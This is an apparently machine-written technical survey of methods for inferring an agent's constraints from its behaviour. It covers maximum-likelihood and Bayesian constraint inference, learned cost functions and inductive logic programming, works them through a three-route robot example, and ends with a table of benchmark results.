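# Logical and statistical methods for inferring an agent's constraints from its behaviour

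## What it means to infer a constraint from behaviour

Constraint inference is the problem of using a record of what an agent did to work out what it will not do. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. The observer has some idea of the agent's goal but no list of the rules it follows. Drivers merging onto a motorway are a typical case. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the proper gap between two cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows when cars move fast in bad weather. An engineer who wanted a self-driving car to keep the same gaps would struggle to write the rule down, but could record drivers who already follow it.

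Methods for inferring constraints from behaviour come from two research traditions. One is statistical and grew out of control theory and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The other is inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. A very small case is enough to compare them.

### A room with three routes

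A robot has to reach a desk, and three routes lead there. Each route crosses one tile with a notable colour and surface; the other tiles are plain. The robot incurs a penalty of 1 for every step.

| Route | Steps | Tile crossed | Colour | Surface | Total reward | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | a | red | wet | −2 | 0 |
| R2 | 3 | b | red | dry | −3 | 0 |
| R3 | 4 | c | grey | dry | −4 | 3 |

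An observer watches the robot three times. It takes R3 every time, although R1 would halve the walk.

A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, which in this example is the tile under the robot. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as move to a neighbouring tile. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. On R1 it would be "at the start, move to a; at a, move to the desk". The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, which is −1 in this example, and the agent tries to maximise the total.

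Together these make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of a series of choices. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six components: a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a map that records the features of each state-action pair, and a reward function. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the room every move succeeds, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. The feature map would record that tile a is red and wet.

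An observer can build this model without knowing what the robot avoids. It is called a *nominal model*, and it includes the environment and the goal but not the unknown constraints. For the room, it predicts R1. Scobee and Sastry describe two ways to obtain a nominal model. A generic nominal model covers a broad class of systems, such as cars, with a simple goal like reaching the destination quickly. A baseline model describes one system at a time when the observer understood it well, such as people crossing an empty floor before somebody puts an obstacle on it. In both cases, the evidence for a constraint is the difference between what the model predicts and what the agent does. If R3 had been the shortest route, the model would have predicted it, and three runs along it would have revealed no constraint.

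### Forbidden pairs and budgets

Scobee and Sastry treat a constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs, C ⊆ S × A, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Imposing C on a model means removing from each state the actions that C forbids there. A constraint on a state contains every pair with that state, a constraint on an action contains every pair with that action, and a constraint on a feature contains every pair with that feature.

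Suppose the observer forbids tile a. This removes every action on a, so a robot standing there would be stuck. Since moves in this room always succeed, a robot that respects the constraint will not step onto a, so the move from the start to a is also removed, which rules out R1. Forbidding the feature "red" rules out R1 and R2 by the same steps, leaving R3 as the best route.

This definition covers both what an agent is unable to do and what it is not allowed to do. Scobee and Sastry imagine a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. Both limits show up as state-action pairs missing from the recorded trajectories, so we can't tell from the trajectories alone which limit is legal and which is mechanical.

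There is another definition, common in reinforcement learning, which works like an account. A *cost function* c(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, zero for harmless pairs and more for objectionable ones. The agent must keep its expected total cost within a budget ε:

`E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ε`

Here E is the average over the agent's possible runs, t counts the steps, and γ is a discount factor that can give later costs less weight (the room example has no discounting, so γ is 1). This cost is separate from the 1 subtracted from the robot's reward at each step.

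The budget ε makes the difference between hard and soft constraints precise. A *hard constraint* is one the agent never breaks, whatever the reward. Liu and colleagues express it by setting ε to the lowest cost any trajectory could have, which is usually zero. A budget of zero is equivalent to a list of forbidden pairs. A *soft constraint* is one the agent usually respects but will break if the reward is high enough. Its ε is larger, and some trajectories may exceed it as long as the average cost does not.

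If each red tile has a cost of 1 and the robot has an average budget of 0.1 per run, its best plan is now to take R1 on one run in ten and R3 on the other nine, for an average reward of −3.8 instead of −4. Liu and colleagues restate the budget as a penalty using a Lagrange multiplier, which is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. In the room the multiplier is 2, so R1 and R3 both come to −4 and mixing them loses nothing. This robot would still have about a 73 per cent chance of taking R3 on three runs in a row, so three recordings of R3 are weak evidence that its rule against red is a hard one.

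### Why a copy or a reward falls short

Behavioural cloning tries to make a second robot behave like the first by fitting a *policy*, a function from states to actions, directly to the recorded state-action pairs. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, notes that such policies often fail in states outside the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues explain that errors also compound, because one wrong action takes the copy off the expert's path and further errors follow. In the room, the copy has one recorded move for each of the four states it leaves on R3. If that route is blocked, it has no basis for choosing between waiting, R1 and R2, and if tile c is painted red, it will still walk straight across.

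*Reward inference*, also called inverse reinforcement learning, is the search for a reward function that explains the behaviour. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) present the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment, such as actions that fail a little more often, can make a learned policy unusable, while the preferences behind it still apply.

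Too many rewards fit the three runs. A reward of zero everywhere makes all routes equally good, so R3 is optimal under it. A bonus of 3 for grey tiles also fits, and so does any penalty above 2 for red ones. *Constraint inference* narrows the possibilities by assuming the reward is known, here −1 per step, and looking only for the missing constraints. This is a substantial assumption, because if the robot's owner had built it to take long routes, the observer would infer a prohibition that does not exist.

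Even with the right reward, several constraints remain possible. The observer could infer a ban on red tiles, separate bans on a and b, or a ban on everything the robot has not been seen to do. Each of these leaves R3 as the best route. A ban on wet tiles alone does not, since R2 is dry and shorter. Some constraints have no visible effect on behaviour. In a simulated grid built by Scobee and Sastry, the true rules prohibited diagonal moves up and to the left. Their method did not find this rule, because an agent crossing from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right would almost never make such a move even if it were allowed.

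A penalty can reproduce the same behaviour as a constraint, but Scobee and Sastry argue for inferring constraints partly because a simple reward plus a few hard constraints is often a shorter description than one complicated reward. A speed limit needs only a single number, whereas a reward with the same effect would have to balance a penalty for speeding against the value of the time saved, and the right penalty would change with the length of the journey and how much of a hurry the driver was in. Their other example is a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. With a finite penalty for collisions, a large enough gain elsewhere would make a collision worthwhile, but the requirement is meant to rule out collisions whatever the gain.

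The two descriptions can also lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Liu and colleagues give an example in which an expert always takes the longer of two paths. The shorter path earns a reward of 10 and runs through a certain state, while the longer path earns 9 and avoids it. An observer can explain the expert's choice by forbidding the state or by attaching a penalty of 1 + η to it, where η is a small positive number. If the longer path earns only 9 − 2η in a new environment, an agent with the prohibition still takes that path, but an agent with the penalty takes the shorter one, which is worth 9 − η after the penalty.

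The same thing happens in the room. A penalty of 2.5 on red keeps the robot on R3. If building work then stretches R3 to six steps, R3 scores −6 and R1 scores −4.5 with its penalty, so the robot crosses the red tile. That is a bad mistake if the first robot kept off red because it marks a live cable under the floor, but sensible if it did so only because red tiles are slow to cross. The three recordings are consistent with both explanations.

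### Predicates and rules

Logic programming provides a notation for "keep off red" that a program can search through and a person can read. Its basic unit is the *atom*, which consists of a *predicate* (a named property or relation) applied to one or more terms. The atom `red(a)` means that tile a is red. Atoms combine into *rules*, and Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, illustrate these with a toy example about happiness:

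`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. The comma means "and", and the capital A is a variable that can stand for anyone. So A is happy if A is a lego builder and enjoys lego.

An ILP system also needs *background knowledge*, the facts and rules it starts with. For the room these might be `red(a)`, `red(b)`, `grey(c)`, `wet(a)`, `dry(b)` and `dry(c)`. ILP systems usually use the closed-world assumption that anything not explicitly true is false, so the background knowledge doesn't need to include the fact that c is not red.

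A prohibition is a rule without a head:

`:- at(T), red(T).`

In answer set programming, a logic language in which a program's solutions are sets of facts, a headless rule excludes every solution that makes its whole body true. The atom `at(T)` means that the robot is on tile T. The robot may not be on a red tile.

This one line covers a, b and any red tile in any other room whose description uses the same predicates. A list of forbidden pairs is much longer. A hall with forty red tiles and four moves on each would need 160 entries, and they would apply only to that hall. Baert uses driving as an example. A set of forbidden pairs learned from traffic has to include every off-road position on the map. A person who learns to drive instead uses the concept "road" and a single rule against leaving it, which also holds in the next town.

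Scobee and Sastry's feature constraints can also forbid "red" in one step, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Rules add more flexible ways to combine properties. Scobee and Sastry combine constraints by taking their union, so forbidding "red" and "wet" excludes tiles that are either. The rule `:- at(T), red(T), wet(T).` excludes only tiles that are both. (It would be wrong here, because it leaves R2 open.) To exclude only those tiles with a feature constraint, somebody would have to add "red and wet" as a separate feature. In both notations, somebody has to supply "red" before any program can use it.

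### Two origins and three positions

Reward inference goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the functions that a given control law optimises for a given dynamical system. As Scobee and Sastry recount, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem to Markov decision processes in 2000, seeking a reward function that makes a given policy optimal. ILP has separate roots, in work on logical induction by Gordon Plotkin in the 1970s and Ehud Shapiro in the 1980s. Muggleton's *Inductive Logic Programming* (1991) used that name for the research area where logic programming and machine learning overlap. The first international workshop took place the same year, according to *ILP turns 20* (Muggleton, De Raedt and colleagues, 2011), which lists explanations that people can read among the field's key goals. The general problem in the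 1991 paper is to find a hypothesis that, together with the background knowledge, entails the observations. Muggleton saw that infinitely many hypotheses might do so, much as many rewards fit one policy, and he wanted the new field to draw on statistics as well as logic.

These traditions lead to three positions on how to infer a constraint. In the statistical position, an observer should infer the constraint that makes the recorded trajectories most probable when added to the nominal model. In the logical position, the observer should look for the shortest rule, in a given vocabulary, that permits the recorded behaviour and excludes known violations. Baert develops a position that combines the two. Statistical inference should first identify the state-action pairs that an unconstrained agent would probably use but the observed agent never does. An inductive logic programming (ILP) system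 can then take these pairs as negative examples and generalise them into a rule.

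## The statistical position: the constraint that makes the behaviour most probable

The statistical position treats forgone reward as evidence of a constraint. If the observer knows what an agent was trying to earn, and the agent could have earned more than it did, then something probably stopped it. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car following another car, which suddenly swerves. Both cars are trying to follow the road without hitting anything, so an obstacle is a good explanation for the swerve, and the car behind can take evasive action before its own sensors detect one.

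Forgone reward suggests that there is a constraint but doesn't identify it. In 2018 Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay published a method that samples trajectories with a higher reward than the recorded ones and infers that the constraint is among the features that appear only in the better trajectories. In the room with three routes, the candidates are red, wet, tile a and tile b. Scobee and Sastry pointed out that the method has no principled way to rank them, and proposed ranking each candidate by how probable it would make the recorded behaviour.

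Scobee (2020) argues in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inference from forgone reward also has a practical advantage, because it needs only safe, successful runs. In earlier work, he had learned people's sense of safety by asking them about a robot as they watched it perform a task. That method yields information about a limit only when the person already thinks the robot is behaving unsafely.

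### The maximum entropy model

To rank constraints by probability, the observer needs a model of an agent that usually chooses well but not always. A perfect optimiser with no constraints would take R1 every time, and a single run on R3 would then be impossible. Scobee and Sastry use the *maximum entropy model*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought to reward inference in 2008. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the average features of the recorded behaviour, and the model picks the most random of them, so that the observer assumes as little as possible beyond the data. The result is a simple formula, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses:

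`P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z`

Here ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its total reward. Z is the *partition function*, the sum of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how closely the agent follows the goal of maximising reward. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the scale of the reward, so β is 1 in the room example.

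The three routes, R1, R2 and R3, have rewards of −2, −3 and −4, whose exponentials are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018. These sum to Z = 0.203. Dividing each exponential by Z gives the routes probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so an unconstrained robot would take R3 on about one run in eleven.

If the scale β were 3, the probability of R3 would be about 0.002, and the same recordings would be much stronger evidence of a constraint. An observer who overestimates how careful the robot is will therefore attribute its mistakes to a constraint.

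### From likelihood to forbidden routes

Imposing a constraint C removes some trajectories, so the partition function becomes a sum over those that remain:

`Z(C) = Σ exp(R(ξ)), over the trajectories ξ that C permits`

The observer wants the probability of each constraint given the recorded runs, D. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the constraint's prior probability times its *likelihood*, P(D | C), which is the probability of the recordings if C is the true constraint. Scobee and Sastry give every constraint the same prior, so only the likelihood matters. If the N recorded runs are independent, it is:

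`P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)^N, over the recorded trajectories ξ`

This holds only if C permits every recorded run. If C forbids even one, the likelihood is zero, which, as Stocking and colleagues note, is worse than having no constraint.

The numerator depends only on the recordings and the known reward, so the observer can't change it by choosing a different C. The best constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C). To make Z(C) small, C has to remove the trajectories with the highest rewards, which are also the most probable ones under the nominal model. Stocking and colleagues write the relation as:

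`Z(C) = Z₀ (1 − Φ)`

Z₀ is the partition function of the nominal model, and Φ is the probability that an unconstrained agent would break C at some point in its run. So among the constraints that the observed agent never broke, the method selects the one that an unconstrained agent would be most likely to break.

| Tiles forbidden | Routes left | Z(C) | Probability of R3 | Likelihood of three runs on R3 |
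|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | R1, R2, R3 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.0007 |
| a | R2, R3 | 0.068 | 0.269 | 0.019 |
| a and b | R3 | 0.018 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding a makes the three recordings about 27 times more probable, and forbidding b as well makes them certain. Forbidding b alone gives them a likelihood of only 0.0017, because R1 is still open and a free robot would usually take it.

A larger environment has too many routes to list, so Scobee and Sastry compute Φ by simulating the unconstrained agent forward in time. An algorithm from Ziebart and colleagues counts how often an agent is expected to meet each feature, so a route over two red tiles would count twice. But one red tile is enough to break the rule, so Scobee and Sastry modify the algorithm to count only first encounters. For each state and time step, it tracks the share of runs that have already met each feature, and adds only the runs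 that meet it for the first time. One pass gives Φ for every state, action and feature.

### Adding one constraint at a time

A grid of 81 tiles has 2^81 possible sets of forbidden tiles, or about 2.4 × 10^24. Choosing the best combination of a given number of constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which there is no known fast exact algorithm. Scobee and Sastry use a greedy algorithm, meaning one that makes the best single choice at each round without looking ahead:

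1. Start with the nominal model and no constraints.
2. Compute Φ for each single state, action and feature.
3. Discard every candidate that would forbid a recorded run.
4. Add the remaining candidate with the highest Φ to the model.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model until a further constraint improves the fit too little.

They prove that after i rounds the greedy set removes at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best possible set of i constraints would remove. This bound is 75 per cent after two rounds and never falls below about 63 per cent. The guarantee covers only how much probability the constraints remove, and a set can remove a lot without containing the true constraints.

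In the room, the algorithm discards c, grey and dry in the first round because R3 uses them. Red has a Φ of 0.910, a and wet each have 0.665, and b has 0.245. The algorithm picks red, which leaves R3 as the only route. If the observer supplies only tiles as candidates, the algorithm picks a and then b.

The ban on red scores highest partly because it covers more tiles. Stocking and colleagues warn that a large region can "explain away" more of an agent's odd behaviour than a small one, so they recommend comparing candidates of equal size. Scobee and Sastry, by contrast, consider it a strength of their method that states, actions and features can be compared directly. Likelihood can't distinguish a ban on red from separate bans on a and b, however many recordings there are.

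Removing the moves onto a forbidden tile can create dead ends, meaning states with no permitted action. If the only exit from the plain tile before b leads onto b, a ban on b also rules out the move onto that plain tile. Scobee and Sastry remove moves into dead ends too, repeating this until no new dead ends appear. Otherwise, the model would still include routes that an agent who obeys the constraint could never finish.

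### Why likelihood alone forbids too much

Adding a constraint can lower Z(C) but never raise it. As long as the recorded runs remain legal, each added constraint therefore makes them at least as probable as before. Scobee and Sastry observe that if the observer considers every set of state-action pairs, the best choice is always to forbid every pair that does not appear in the recordings. In the room, this would mean banning every move off R3.

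One remedy is to limit the candidates to a library of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise the size of the constraint set. This fits the field's usual aim, which *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as recovering the minimum constraint set that best explains the data. Liu and colleagues write the penalised score as log Φ − α|C|, where |C| is the size of the constraint set and α is the penalty for each addition. If each forbidden tile counts as 1, forbidding both a and b scores higher than forbidding a alone only when α is below about 0.31. Somebody has to choose α, and the score does not depend on the number of recorded runs.

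Scobee and Sastry's algorithm decides when to stop adding constraints by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the recorded trajectories and the distribution that the model predicts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a set threshold, the algorithm stops without adding it. Scobee and Sastry avoided a rule based on the likelihood itself because the likelihood shrinks with every extra recording, even when each one is equally probable.

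With tiles as candidates, the divergence in the room starts at 2.41, falls to 1.31 when the algorithm forbids a, and reaches zero when it also forbids b. Both drops are far above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their experiments. If the room had a fourth route of seven steps over a blue tile, a robot free to use that tile would still take R3 on 95 per cent of its runs once a and b were forbidden. The tile's absence from three recordings would therefore be very weak evidence that it is forbidden. Forbidding it would reduce the divergence by only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm rightly stops.

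If the fourth route had six steps, however, the reduction would be 0.13, and the algorithm would forbid blue, even though a robot free to step on blue would have about a 68 per cent chance of producing the same three recordings. The rule does not depend on the number of runs, so it would give the same decision after 300 runs on R3 as after three. In the seven-step case, 300 runs without a single step on blue would be strong evidence that blue is forbidden (a robot free to step on it would manage this less than once in a million attempts), but the algorithm would still stop without forbidding blue.

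*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) shows the same problem in a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations. The first few constraints increased the likelihood sharply, and then the gains shrank. The fifth constraint was true, but the sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The method missed true constraints outside that area.

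### What the method assumes

The observer must know the reward, as with any constraint inference of this kind, and must also know how each action changes the state. Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when those changes are deterministic. When they are random, as on a slippery floor, a trajectory's probability depends on chance as well as on the agent's choices. Scobee and Sastry suggest an adjustment for this case, which assumes that somebody kept only the runs that stayed within the constraints. If an action slips onto a forbidden tile one time in five, a fifth of its uses will be missing from the recordings, and the model rescales the probabilities of the other outcomes to match.

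The 2021 work on stochastic demonstrations uses a more thorough approach, *maximum causal entropy*, which assigns each action a probability based only on what the agent knows at that step. Liu and colleagues explain that this approach counts an action as permitted if its chance of leading to a forbidden state is below a set limit.

Scobee and Sastry also require that no recorded run breaks the constraint. If the robot crosses tile a in even one of a hundred runs, the likelihood of a ban on tile a is zero.

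### Tests in simulation and with people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm in a simulated 9-by-9 grid. An agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one, moving in any of eight directions, and its reward was the negative of the distance it covered. Some cells also produced a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true model contained constraints on states, actions and features. The algorithm received 100 demonstrations and the nominal model, which lacked these constraints. It found a feature constraint first, then an action constraint, then a state constraint, all of which agreed with the true model. It missed the ban on diagonal moves up and to the left.

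They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten independent draws for each setting. The model inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false. When there are few demonstrations, a good fit to them is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are real.

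The simulated agents followed the same maximum entropy model that the algorithm assumes, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether the model suits real behaviour. In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked across a floor around an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells. They learned the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, then used the recordings with the obstacle to look for forbidden cells.

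The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked, because the cells it had marked already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three free cells. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, but it could also have added more false cells. The result is encouraging because the method used data from real walking, though one obstacle with one start and one goal is a small test. And since people can't walk through an obstacle, the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds rules that people could break but choose not to.

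Stocking and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, whose position and speed vary continuously. They divided the combinations of angle and speed into 100 equal cells and forbade one. The pendulum had to swing between randomly chosen start and end states in five seconds with as little effort as possible. Of 100 random pairs, 65 were physically feasible and served as demonstrations. An optimal controller generated these demonstrations, so they did not follow the maximum entropy model. The method still identified constraints accurately, and it could do so when the demonstrations covered only a small part of the possible states. Dividing a system into cells becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the greedy method to develop a neural version.

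### A distribution over constraints

The greedy algorithm returns one set of constraints and no measure of confidence in it. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead gives a *posterior*, the probability of each possible set of constraints given the recordings.

Suppose the observer in the room example initially considers the three hypotheses in the table equally probable. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives posteriors of about 0.001 for no constraint, 0.019 for a ban on a, and 0.980 for a ban on both tiles. After a single run on R3, they would have been 0.07, 0.20 and 0.74. The posterior therefore depends on the number of recordings, which is not a factor in the stopping rule.

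The inference also depends on the prior. An observer who thinks constraints are rare might start with probabilities of 0.90 for no constraint, 0.09 for a ban on tile a and 0.01 for a ban on both tiles. The same three runs would then give posterior probabilities of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.81. The ban on both tiles is still the most probable explanation, but the observer is much less certain of it.

With equal priors, the most restrictive hypothesis still comes first because it has the highest likelihood, but the observer can see when its lead is small. In the room with the seven-step route, a ban on blue is the more probable hypothesis once a and b are ruled out, but its posterior is only 0.54, so three recordings have barely moved it from 0.5.

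With many states, there are too many possible sets to score them all. According to Liu and colleagues, Papadimitriou and colleagues sample candidates instead. Each candidate marks every state as forbidden or permitted and includes a penalty for breaking the constraint. The algorithm computes how a nearly optimal agent would act under that candidate, and then how probable the recorded actions would be. Repeating this many times yields candidates roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The observer can take the most probable candidate or average over all of them. Averaging gives each state a probability of being forbidden. In the room, with equal priors, that probability would be 0.999 for a and 0.980 for b.

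Because this likelihood is a product of the probabilities of single actions, Papadimitriou and colleagues can use partial trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs. Their method also handles uncertain transitions and imperfect demonstrations. They report that it finds more accurate constraints than earlier methods, which leads to safer policies. However, it is computationally demanding because every candidate requires a new policy, and Liu and colleagues note that it has mainly been limited to discrete states. The later paper *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids the repeated policy calculations by having people rank groups of demonstrations, some of which may violate the constraints more severely than others.

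A posterior can also help the observer decide what to record next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) samples several possible constraints from a posterior and uses them to generate informative demonstrations. In the room, the observer is almost certain about a and b but has learned almost nothing about blue. A fourth recording of R3 would barely help, but if R3 were blocked, a robot that avoids a and b would have to either cross the blue tile or stay where it is.

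## The statistical position in large environments: learned cost functions

Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm scores every candidate constraint, which is feasible in a room with three routes or a grid of 81 tiles but not for a robot with joints. Researchers often test reinforcement learning on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot whose state is described by 113 numbers and whose action is described by 8. Splitting each of these 121 numbers into only ten intervals gives 10^121 cells to score.

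Continuous values also weaken the evidence, because the ant almost never returns to exactly the same state. Nearly every state-action pair is therefore missing from the recordings, and a missing pair on its own is very weak evidence of a constraint. The observer has to generalise from recorded pairs to similar ones. The greedy algorithm also needs the probability of each next state, which an observer with only a simulator can't look up.

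Shehryar Malik, Usman Anwar and colleagues addressed these problems in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by training a neural network to recognise forbidden pairs. Their method needs a simulator for practice runs, but it doesn't need a list of candidates or a table of probabilities.

### A network in place of the list

The network takes a state and an action and returns a score g(s, a) between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the pair is allowed, and a score near 0 means it is forbidden, so 1 − g can serve as the cost function. A trajectory's score, g(ξ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to 0.

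In the greedy algorithm, a constraint either removes a trajectory from the partition function or leaves it in. The network does this by degrees, multiplying each trajectory's term by its score:

`Z(θ) = Σ exp(R(ξ)) g_θ(ξ)`

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The log-likelihood per recorded run is then:

`L(θ) = average of [R(ξ) + log g_θ(ξ)] over the recorded runs − log Z(θ)`

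Training changes θ in small steps that increase L. The gradient gives the direction of each step:

`∇L(θ) = average of ∇log g_θ(ξ) over the recorded runs − average of ∇log g_θ(ξ) over the learner's runs`

The learner is a simulated agent that pursues the known reward under the current version of the constraint. Each step raises the scores of pairs that the observed agent uses and lowers the scores of pairs that the learner uses. If both use a pair equally often, the two effects cancel.

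In the room, suppose the network initially scores tiles a, b and c at 0.5 each and the plain tiles at 1. The learner then behaves like an unconstrained robot, taking R1, R2 and R3 with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The observed robot always takes R3, so the gradients for the log scores of a, b and c are −0.665, −0.245 and +0.910, and a's score falls faster than b's. If a's score has fallen to 0.05 and c's has risen to 0.9 while b's is still 0.5, the learner takes R2 on about 52 per cent of its runs, and the gradient now lowers b's log score more than a's. The greedy algorithm forbids the same two tiles in the same order, but in separate rounds.

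A real network computes its scores from shared parameters, so they don't change independently. If the input includes colour, lowering the score of tile a will probably lower the score of tile b too, because both are red. If the input includes position, the scores of harmless tiles near a may also fall.

### The training loop

The learner's behaviour depends on the constraint, and the update to the constraint depends on the learner's behaviour. The method therefore alternates between them:

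1. Train the learner to maximise the reward under the current constraint.
2. Record a sample of the learner's runs.
3. Update the network several times with the gradient.
4. Return to step 1 with the new constraint.

Step 1 is a standard constrained reinforcement learning problem, with 1 − g as the cost. Malik and colleagues want hard constraints, which would require a budget of zero, but no policy could meet that budget because the network's output never quite reaches 1, so every trajectory has some cost. They therefore use a very small budget and enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the policy's cost exceeds the budget. The learner also receives a bonus for randomness, which keeps its behaviour close to the maximum entropy model.

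Training the learner takes a long time, so step 3 reuses the same runs for several updates. After the first update these runs are out of date, because the learner produced them under an older constraint. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each step a weight:

`ω(s, a) = g_new(s, a) / g_old(s, a)`

If the score of tile a has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, each visit to a now counts as a fifth of a visit. The correction assumes that Z has barely changed, but in the room, with b and c still at 0.5, this fall would cut Z by more than half. The weighted runs would then give 0.13 for the learner's use of a, instead of the correct 0.28. To limit such errors, Malik and colleagues end step 3 early if the KL divergence between the old and new policies might exceed a threshold. They tested the effect of removing the weights or the early stopping on a simulated runner called the half-cheetah,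 and found that both were important to the method's success.

The last component is a penalty against forbidding too much:

`−δ Σ |1 − g_θ(ξ)|, over the recorded runs and the learner's runs`

The constant δ is between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps scores near 1 unless a lower score improves the likelihood enough to outweigh it. It has the same purpose as the penalty α|C| on the size of a constraint set, but it depends on trajectories, so a region that no run enters adds nothing to it. The gradient has no data there either, so the network extrapolates its score for such a region from other pairs.

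Malik and colleagues first tested the method on a small track where an agent earns a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a golden tile. They intended the agent to go round clockwise, but an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping back and forth on one tile. They also used two robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, which move backwards more easily than forwards, and forbade positions behind x = −3. The method matched the expert's performance in these tests. A classifier trained only to distinguish expert runs from unconstrained ones did much worse. Another baseline, which added log g to the reward as a penalty, did as well as the full method until the researchers transferred the learned scores to different robots.

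### When chance decides part of the outcome

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihood formula, like Scobee and Sastry's, holds only for deterministic environments. A robot choosing between a corridor and a lift illustrates the problem in other environments. The corridor always takes three steps. The lift takes one step half the time and seven steps the other half, so its average is four. With a penalty of 1 per step, the corridor is the better choice.

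The trajectory formula weights each outcome by its probability and by the exponential of its reward. A quick lift ride has a weight of 0.5 × exp(−1), or 0.184, a slow one has 0.0005, and the corridor has 0.050. The formula therefore predicts that the robot will take the lift on 79 per cent of its runs, and that more than 99 per cent of those rides will be quick, as if the robot could choose whether a ride is quick or slow.

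Maximum causal entropy avoids this mistake by calculating each action's probability from Q, the value of taking that action, and V, the value of being in a state:

`π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))`

`Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − c(s, a) + average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′`

`V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), over the actions a`

These formulas omit discounting and include any multiplier in the cost c. Q averages over chance outcomes according to their probabilities, so a lucky outcome gets no extra weight. With no constraint, Q is −4 for the lift and −3 for the corridor, and the robot takes the lift on 27 per cent of its runs.

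If the observer sees the robot take the corridor three times, a ban on the lift makes these recordings about 100 times more probable under the trajectory formula, but only 2.6 times more probable under maximum causal entropy. The trajectory formula treats chance outcomes as the robot's choices, which accounts for most of the apparent evidence for a ban. For larger environments, Baert combines maximum causal entropy with a learned cost function.

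### What the 2022 benchmark measured

Early work on learned constraints had no common tests. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provided a set, with two highway tasks and five simulated robots that had to stay on one side of a line. In the highway tasks, the agent controls a car among traffic replayed from recordings of German motorways, which are divided into 3,041 scenarios.

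The demonstrations come from trained agents, because nobody knows exactly which constraints the real drivers followed. These agents had to obey a speed limit of 40 m/s or keep a minimum gap of 20 m. The tasks therefore test whether a method can recover a simple numerical limit in realistic traffic, which is easier than inferring the unwritten rules of human drivers.

The developers evaluated each inferred constraint through the policy that it produced. They measured how often that policy broke the true constraint, and how much reward it collected before the first violation. These were the violation rates over 100 runs:

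| Task | True constraint | Binary classifier | Penalty in the reward | Malik's method | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | x ≥ −3 | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | ≤ 40 m/s | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
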